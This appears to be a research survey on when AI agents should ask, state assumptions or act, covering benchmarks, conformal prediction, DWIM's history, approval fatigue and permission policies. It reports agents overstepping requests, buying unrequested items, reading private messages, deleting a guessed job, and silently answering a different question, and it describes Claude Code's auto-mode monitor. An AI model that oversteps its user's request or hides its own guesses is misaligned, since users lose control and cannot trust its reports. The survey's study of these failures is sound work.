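Stating an assumption saves money here because the person can often undo the mistake for 10 instead of losing 100. But if the agent deletes files that have no backup and only then reports its assumption, the person learns what went wrong but can't get the files back, so r = L. The cost becomes s + (1 − p)L, or 11, which is the cost of silence plus the cost of reading the report. Before an irreversible act like this, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is greater than c/L, which is 5% in this example.

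### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version of this comparison, which can also help an agent choose between questions. Let b(θ) be the agent's probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the usefulness of action a if they do. The best the agent can expect from acting immediately is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

The value of a question q is the improvement it should bring:

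VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y stands for the agent's probabilities after hearing that answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts without asking.

In the earlier example, the agent that had to "send the report to the team" gave email a probability of 55%, a chat message 35% and a shared folder 10%. If the right choice is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing, sending an email immediately is worth 55 on average. Asking "Email, chat or shared folder?" first raises that to 100, so the question is worth 45. Asking "By email?" is worth only 35, because after a "no" the agent would choose chat and sometimes be wrong. Asking who wrote the report is worth nothing, because no answer would change what the agent does.

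Many systems ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an agent is 90% sure, and asking would take 5 minutes of the user's time. It should ask if a mistake would waste 100 minutes, because assuming would then waste 10 minutes on average, but not if a mistake would waste 10 minutes, because assuming would then waste only 1 on average.

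Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing animals (where a correct answer was worth 1), medical diagnosis (where it was worth 10), and choosing flights and products. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on probabilities from the language model itself, so if the model gives a wrong guess a probability of 99%, the system will usually act without asking. Sampling several answers doesn't reliably reveal the problem, because they may all share the same wrong reading.

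### When an answer does not settle the matter

The simple comparison assumes that an answer always corrects a wrong guess. If it does so only with probability g, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − p)(1 − g)L. With the earlier numbers and g = 0.7, this is 8, which is worse than stating the assumption. In that example, asking has the lowest expected loss only if g is at least 0.94.

Asking may not supply the missing detail, because the person may not have decided yet or may find the question hard to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) considers a robot that has to find out which of several similar objects a person wants. The robot can ask about whichever visible feature, such as colour or shape, best narrows down the candidates. But the paper points out that a question chosen this way can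 be difficult for the person, who may then give a wrong or uncertain answer and face more questions. It therefore also considers how easy a question is to answer.

The agent may also stop asking too soon. In tests of questioning over several turns, Huang and colleagues found that models detected that information was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems that lacked two facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. The order of questions also mattered in tasks based on clinical guidelines, where one finding determines which test is relevant next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually obtained all the information they needed.

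### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A model's confidence is more useful if someone has checked it against cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a robot planner that uses this kind of check. In one example, a person asks a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

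KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for anything not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. Its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids penalising a step because its description is long.
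3. Before using the robot, the researchers put 400 past cases through the same process and labelled the right option in each. They recorded 1 minus the score of the right option, so a high value means that the model gave the right answer little probability.
4. They sort these 400 values and choose a cut-off, q̂. For a success rate of 85%, the basic rule takes the 341st smallest value.
5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

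Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, so the robot keeps options that score at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.25, the robot asks which bowl to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85, no other option can reach 0.2, so the robot goes ahead.

This technique is called conformal prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 past cases, its value is equally likely to fall at any position in a ranking of all 401. The chance that it falls at or below the cut-off is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. So at least 85% of the time, the options the robot keeps include the right one, and a person who answers correctly will pick it. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular past cases they collected. For tasks with several steps, they rank each past case by the step where the right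 option scored lowest.

KnowNo's guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but with a poor model the system has to ask for help more often. On kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85%, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with the older GPT-3.5.

The guarantee depends on the past cases resembling the new ones. If the robot moves to a kitchen with different objects, or works for someone who phrases requests differently, the guarantee no longer holds until the researchers label new examples, which took them about an hour and a half for 400 single-step cases. The guarantee is also an average, so the robot could succeed on nearly all the easy requests and far fewer of the hard ones. Unless the user sets a stricter target for dangerous tasks, KnowNo gives a mistake that could start a fire the same weight as one that puts an apple in the wrong place.

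Ren and colleagues also assume that the text fully describes the scene and that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. Their guarantee covers only the choice of step. In the real kitchen, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%.

Meeting the target can also take many questions. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it knew only in part. With a target of 75%, KnowNo planned 76% of the trials correctly, compared with 41% for a robot that never asked. But it needed help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, so the person had to stay nearby almost every time.

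### Later robots

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. The system samples several possible movements from the robot's controller, predicts what each would achieve and describes the results in words. A vision-language model compares these descriptions with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. As in KnowNo, past cases determine which options remain. The robot acts if one movement remains and asks about the instruction if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to step in and trains on the correction. The paper reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model. Separating the two kinds of request matters because answering "left or right?" takes a few seconds, while guiding a robot's arm takes much longer.

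*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model that plans a robot's actions, for use with conformal prediction. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a different check from earlier work. It lists the objects in the scene in a different order and runs the same request again. If the robot's chosen action changes, the request is probably ambiguous and the robot asks. The check needs no labelled cases, but it misses requests that the model misreads in the same way every time.

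### Taking details out of solvable tasks

To weigh asking against assuming, a developer also has to know how much damage a missing detail does. LHAW, a benchmark by Pu and colleagues, measures this by removing details from tasks that agents can otherwise do. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real code). From MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers kept only tasks that several leading models had solved with the full instructions. TheAgentCompany was too hard for that, so they accepted tasks that agents could at least half complete.

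A language model picked out details in each instruction and rated how critical each one was and how easily an agent could guess it. It then rewrote the instruction without one or two of them. Agents attempted each new version several times, and the researchers sorted the versions by what happened:

| Class | Result without the missing details |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed |
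| Divergent | At least one attempt succeeded, but the results varied |
| Benign | The attempts reliably succeeded |

The final benchmark excludes versions in which removing a detail left a different but complete task. For example, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a clear request for all users if the age range is removed. The benchmark has 285 versions.

The table shows results on MCP-Atlas. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

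| Model | Full instructions | One detail removed | One removed, could ask | Two details removed | Two removed, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

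When one detail was removed from the instructions, Opus 4.5's score fell from 100% to 60.5%. Giving it a tool for asking a simulated user questions raised the score by 13.2 points. When two details were removed, the score fell further, but the tool raised it by 41.9 points, perhaps because the user had more to tell the model. The two groups contain different tasks, and the group with one missing detail has only 38, so its 13.2-point gain amounts to five tasks.

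These drops are larger than a typical omission would cause. The researchers used Opus 4.5 as one of the models to select solvable tasks, so its score of 100% partly reflects that selection. They also chose the mix of versions, and half of those from MCP-Atlas were outcome-critical.

Asking questions helped mainly where the agent usually failed without them. It raised Opus 4.5's score from 14% to 70% on the outcome-critical versions, but only from 73% to 77% on the divergent ones and from 90% to 100% on the benign ones. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on the benign versions when it could ask, but only by two tasks.

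Access to the question tool made much less difference in TheAgentCompany, where no model gained more than about seven points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% with the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts there and gained nothing, but it had already scored 79% without asking. All these agents had a prompt with a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the tool. Without that reminder, they would probably have asked less often.

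The test also compared ways of hiding a detail. Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of the altered TheAgentCompany tasks when the detail was deleted, but 19.2% when a vague phrase replaced it. One instruction originally gave the exact colour code for a spreadsheet's header cells. Deleting the code left an instruction to change the background colour, while the vague version replaced it with "a specific shade of blue". An agent given the vague version has enough information to pick a blue and carry on, although "a specific shade" suggests that the person has one in mind.

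### Early and late answers

An answer may arrive too late to be much use. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on 84 tasks from LHAW. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers sent them the missing detail at a set point, measured as a percentage of the steps the agents needed with full instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts.

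| Missing detail | Full instructions | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by halfway through the task. In one task, the user wanted spreadsheet data as CSV, a simple table format, but the agents chose JSON. By the midpoint, two of the three models had built their work around JSON and had to discard several steps. The benefit of learning missing inputs declined more gradually, probably because agents could find some of them by exploring.

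A late answer usually helps less than an early one, but it can still help. According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer at all, but the detailed results don't support such a general claim. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a goal, input or constraint 90% of the way through a task still did better than agents that never learned it. The clearest case of harm, a late input on MCP-Atlas, is based on 28 combinations of model and task, so the eight-point difference amounts to about two combinations.

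In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions whenever they chose, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. That looks late for a question about the goal, but the delay may have done little harm. The timing of answers about goals made no clear difference on TheAgentCompany, where agents failed most tasks even with full instructions.

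The share of sessions in which a model asks a question also depends heavily on the setup. Pu and colleagues gave the same three models the same reminder to ask, and the models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of their attempts on TheAgentCompany. Gulati and colleagues used only seven of the benchmark's tasks. Neither set of figures is a stable measure of a model's tendency to ask questions.

### Looking compared with asking

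It makes sense for an agent to look for a missing dataset itself but to ask a traveller about their budget. But an agent often has to start work before it can tell which kind of information is missing, or that anything is missing at all.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that only a person could close. One request was to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing data without specifying how quick. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the written request. An agent can identify some gaps only after looking at the data, for example by finding that the table records durations but has no column for "quick".

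The agents still missed many gaps after looking. Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the coding tasks, no model completed more than 9.4%. The test is harsh because one unresolved gap fails the task and the researchers chose gaps that agents could not guess. It measures how well agents find such gaps but doesn't show how common they are in ordinary work.

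Many other details may or may not be on record. A manager's longest acceptable delivery time, for example, could be in an old order. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model how long an agent should search before asking. Let h be the probability that the answer is in the records, and f the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

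h f (1 − f)ᵏ / [1 − h + h(1 − f)ᵏ]

If h is 60% and f is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure and about 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer was never there.

The best time to ask depends on how disruptive an interruption is. In one example, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, each search 0.1 and the time taken to answer 1, and the person is free half the time. If the penalty for the interruption itself is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. If that penalty is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three failed searches.

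An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner. If it still has to compare suppliers' prices, it can ask the manager about delivery times and do that while it waits for an answer. An agent with nothing else to do may be better off checking old orders first.

It also helps if the agent can withdraw a question after finding the answer. In another of their examples, this option lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the person had to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the agent with the fewest questions does not always have the lowest total cost. The model assumes that the agent knows all these probabilities, and that every search result and answer is correct. A real agent may find an old order and not realise that the manager's requirements have changed.

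Looking up information can also invade other people's privacy. In *AURA* (2026), by Li, Liu and colleagues, a user in a simulated town asks where someone called Lin Wei is, and may really want to know whether she is free to talk. An agent can find out by checking her private status. The researchers limited the number of lookups according to how far the user's real need seemed to go beyond the words of the question. On 50 factual questions, this method averaged 1.4 lookups and 69.6% accuracy, while an agent that always made all eight lookups reached 76.6%. On 30 questions involving private information, the limited agent never used a forbidden lookup, while the agent that checked everything used one every time. A clarifying question such as "Do you want to know if she's free?" would interrupt the user but protect Lin Wei's privacy until they answered.

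### The case against frequent questions

Most details that people leave out are not worth asking about. Suppose an agent has to fill in 20 minor details, with a 98% chance of getting each one right and a loss of 10 for each mistake. The expected loss from guessing is 20 × 0.02 × 10 = 4. If each question carries a loss of 5, asking about all 20 details carries a loss of 100.

Extra questions also bring diminishing benefits. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability and counted its questions over 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. The last column shows the increase in the share of each task's checkpoints that the agent reached, compared with runs where it could not ask.

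| What the agent was told about the user | Questions asked | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions brought most of the improvement. The 62 extra questions in the second row added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. The agent asked fewer questions when it had information that the user was busy, and the questions it dropped were on average less useful than the ones it still asked.

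A model that asks more questions does not necessarily choose them better. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points from the question tool, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. A language model that reviewed the conversations judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any. The reviewer also often flagged messages that bundled several questions. Such messages may be harder to answer, but they interrupt the person only once.

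Simply making models more willing to ask could therefore interrupt many people who had been clear, as GPT-4o's judgments in Su and Cardie's test suggest. Trinh and colleagues count such interruptions in their benchmark's main score. It combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that addressed a real gap:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

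An agent that asks 50 questions and finds 80% of the gaps scores 14.5% if only 8% of its questions are relevant. Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks, and almost half of its questions were not about a real gap.

Training can improve both parts of the score. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The trained model found more gaps, asked a higher share of useful questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though each test used only 30 tasks.

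Newer models don't always ask for clarification more often. In a piece-placing task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), with the scene given as text, GPT-5 asked in 23.8% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 in 1.6%. These rates don't show which model had the best judgment, since a model that resolves more references correctly has less need to ask.

Questions cause more delay when one person supervises several agents, because the others have to wait while one gets an answer. Wang and colleagues show that ranking each question separately can't give the best order. For example, a manager has two agents waiting. The more urgent one has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, and the less urgent one has a 10% chance. The manager should answer the more urgent agent first. But if a third agent arrives whose answer is certainly not in the records, the manager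 should start with the less urgent agent and let the more urgent one search. The more urgent agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free to help the third.

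## Does it help if the model states its assumptions?

An agent that states its assumption and carries on doesn't have to wait for an answer. The idea is older than language models. In the 1960s, the programmer Warren Teitelman wrote a tool called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which corrected mistakes in Lisp programs. It later became part of Interlisp, a Lisp programming system. DWIM mostly replaced wrong details, such as misspellings, instead of supplying missing ones, but Teitelman faced the same choice about what to tell the user.

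### "Do What I Mean"

DWIM ran when Lisp did not recognise a name. In an example from the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, a user types PRETTYPRNT instead of the command PRETTYPRINT. DWIM searches a list of commands that this user often runs, finds a close match, prints "=PRETTYPRINT" and runs the command.

If the mistake was inside a program the user had written, DWIM's response depended on its mode. In trusting mode, it usually changed the program, printed a line showing the old and new spelling, and continued. In cautious mode, it printed the proposed change with a question mark and waited. If the user did nothing for a set number of seconds, DWIM filled in the default answer, normally "yes", and made the change.

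In trusting mode, DWIM made assumptions and stated them, and in cautious mode it asked clarifying questions with a time limit. The manual says DWIM always tells the user what it does, but it also lists a few changes that DWIM makes without a message. For example, if someone defined a function with the abbreviation F/L and left out the list of variables, DWIM supplied "(X)" without mentioning it.

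The Interlisp-D Reference Manual argues that DWIM does no harm even when it is wrong. The program had already stopped with an error, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and an undo command could reverse the correction. The one exception it allows is a correction that starts destroying information before the user can interrupt, which it says had not yet happened. An older manual, *Automatic Error Correction*, makes the same argument from experience with perhaps fifty users.

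DWIM's best-known failure is an example of this exception. FOLDOC's *DWIM* reproduces the story from the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang and folklore. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at the Xerox PARC research centre. A colleague typed "delete *$" to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so the system reported that it was assuming he meant "delete *", and began deleting every file. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

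The story may have been embellished, but it shows when stating an assumption doesn't help. The message was clear and accurate but of little use, because the deletion started immediately. A person needs time to object before the action or a way to undo it afterwards. Without either, as the comparison of expected costs showed, the message only gives them more to read.

FOLDOC also records that DWIM suited Teitelman's own typing errors but often mangled other people's. Some of those users said the initials stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, quotes a different objection from a Lisp textbook. The more malformed input a system accepts, the fewer errors it reports, so mistakes that would have been easy to detect stay hidden.

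### Reports that answer a different question

When a research agent misunderstands a query, it still produces a long report with sources, and the user may not notice that the report answers a different question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, from October 2026, used a set of tests called UNDERSPEC-DR to measure how often this happens.

To learn what people leave out, the researchers collected two weeks of queries from three junior scientists using a research agent for their own work. They compared each first attempt with the version that produced a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query contained information that the first lacked. Of these final queries, 45% added scope, such as a period or a population, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added a preference about criteria or format.

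A language model then removed the same kinds of detail from complete queries in three existing benchmarks, replacing technical terms with generic words. Two of the researchers checked the edited queries. Three agents answered both versions of each query, and another model scored every report against what the complete query asked for. The table shows these coverage scores, out of 100, and how the agents responded when all the details were missing.

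| Benchmark | Agent | Coverage, complete query | Coverage, details removed | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 21.5 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 33.4 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 30.8 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
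| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 52.4 | 37.7 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 20.7 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 25.8 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 39.1 | 21.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 25.9 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Coverage fell by between 26% and 65%. These queries were vaguer than most people's first attempts, since only 21% of the 176 real ones lacked more than one type of information. But a single missing detail was often enough to lower scores. Removing the scope lowered them significantly in seven of nine comparisons, as did obscuring the technical terms. Removing preferences did so in four, although few of the ResearchQA queries contained any.

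One query was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation was left out, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from their lungs, and its coverage score fell from 83 to 42.

A user who checked the references would probably not discover that the agent had answered the wrong question. The researchers measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them. When they removed all the details from the queries, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. (Tongyi-DR does not cite its sources explicitly.) The researchers conclude that vague queries do not cause more hallucination. That is a little strong, because a non-significant difference does not prove that nothing changed, and the measure does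 not cover claims without citations. Even when the query was complete, about half of DR Tulu's cited documents did not support its claims.

The agents' searches suggest that the filled-in details came from training. When the query was vague, the agents took fewer of their search terms from it and used more terms that appeared in neither the query nor anything they had retrieved. They also found more new documents, but took no more of their later search terms from those documents.

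### Why stated assumptions came with worse answers

The study compared queries that left out the scope, the terminology, the preferences or all three. In three of these four groups, reports that stated an assumption lost more coverage than reports in which the agent showed no awareness of a gap. At first sight, this suggests that the agents would have done better not to state their assumptions.

Another explanation, the paper suggests, is that agents mainly notice the harder gaps. One query concerned the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*, which traps worms in nets. When "a fungus" replaced the name, DR Tulu wrote that it would interpret the question as covering two kinds of system, and its score fell from 75 to 25. No wording could have fixed that report, because nothing in the query indicated the right species. By contrast, when a query about severe eczema lost the word for its severity, the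 agent covered severe cases anyway and got full marks.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 100 queries have a serious gap, which lowers the score by 60 points, and 100 have a mild gap, which lowers it by 20. Stating an assumption changes neither loss. If the agent states an assumption for 40 of the serious gaps and five of the mild ones, the reports that state one lose an average of (40 × 60 + 5 × 20) / 45, or about 56 points. The reports that don't lose an average of (60 × 60 + 95 × 20) / 155, or about 35. Stating assumptions would appear to lower the score by about 20 points, even though it has no effect.

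Because the score measures only the first report, it also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see the mistake and ask again. The researchers classified agents partly by their reasoning, so some "stated" assumptions may not have appeared in the report, where a user would look for them.

Two experiments could answer this question. In the first, an agent would answer the same vague queries many times and be told to state its assumptions in a random half of the runs. Any difference in coverage would then come from the instruction, not the difficulty of the query. The second would test whether stated assumptions help readers, which they could do even if the report itself is no better. Researchers would take finished reports, add an accurate note about the assumptions to a random half, and give them all to people who need a particular answer. They would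 record how often readers notice that a report answers a different question, and how long readers take to get the answer they need.

### Notes, versions and plans

The easiest way for a model to disclose its assumptions is to add a note to its answer, but readers may miss the note among the surrounding text. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* points out that people who know little about a subject may discover what their query lacked only after reading a long report. They would see a note at the top sooner than one deep in the report. The study didn't involve human readers, however, so it can't show whether people use such notes.

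Showing several versions lets the user choose without having to interpret a note. Participants in the study of cultural images wanted this for vague prompts, though their preference doesn't show how well they would choose. Users can compare four pictures in seconds, but comparing four research reports could take them a day. An agent also can't carry out several versions of an action such as deleting a branch and then let the user pick one.

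An editable list of assumptions would suit tasks with many small choices. The tidying robot TidyBot had something similar, a written rule about where clothes go. Rules written by a person were more accurate than the model's, so corrections could have helped. But nobody in that test tried to edit the model's rule, and an owner might not have noticed its errors.

There is more evidence about plans, which an agent can present for approval before it starts work. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that people read plans. A plan arrives once and covers choices that the user probably has opinions about. However, the rejection rate does not show how many wrong assumptions users caught, since they may also reject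 a plan because it is poor or because they have had a better idea.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents have often relied on permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a command before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

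A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless, because if 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

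These testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a real developer. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But even if real developers caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

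A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and almost half of command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Skipping the prompts removes the last chance to stop the kind of guess that made agents overstep in more than half of their actions in tests by Ji and colleagues.

A permission prompt is also a poor way to disclose an assumption. If someone tells an agent to "delete the old one", the agent might ask for permission to delete the branch "payments" without mentioning that it chose that branch from several candidates. If it said "You asked me to delete the old one, and I took that to mean payments, the oldest of three", the user would know what to check. The failure of ordinary prompts therefore does not prove that people would ignore a well-written assumption, though it suggests that they would start to ignore them after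 seeing many.

### Rules that users write in advance

People could tell the agent beforehand what it may do, instead of answering prompts one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

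One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. The last group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
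| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved, when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. It was significantly weaker than the first group's, but the difference from the second group was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Their protection was weak mainly because they postponed most decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 at the time.

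Part of the difference in the last row arises because people who chose "never" for private information didn't see those requests, which left more permissive people to answer them. That can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan says the study cannot identify why these users approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the worst cases.

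Some of the unrequested actions were also things a person might welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight. In the first group, 88% approved the call, as did everyone in the last group who saw the request. The money was imaginary, and the reviewing model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, which a less careful reviewer might not do.

Even so, people who approved every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, a much higher share than the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. People may pay closer attention to short, readable requests than to a long series of shell commands. Participants reported a high level of control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control did not indicate how well they were protected.

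Yan suggests that interfaces offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient the user has repeatedly approved. Another suggestion is a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. DWIM's cautious mode similarly waited a few seconds and then answered "yes". The restriction to reversible actions is important because the countdown may end while the user is away from the screen and hasn't agreed to the action.

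### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version had a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (listed in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that agents have to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

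The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want. Under another part, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. On a natural reading, an agent that chose a $400 limit for a "reasonable" flight should not let the traveller believe that the limit was their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

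The case for relying on judgment is that no list of rules could specify which missing details matter. A wrong file format may be trivial in one task and ruin another. But a model can only use its judgment on missing details it notices, and the research agents usually showed no sign of noticing them.

Anthropic's approach for Claude Code relies less on the agent's own judgment. In auto mode, a second model checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic instructs this model to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of the company's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

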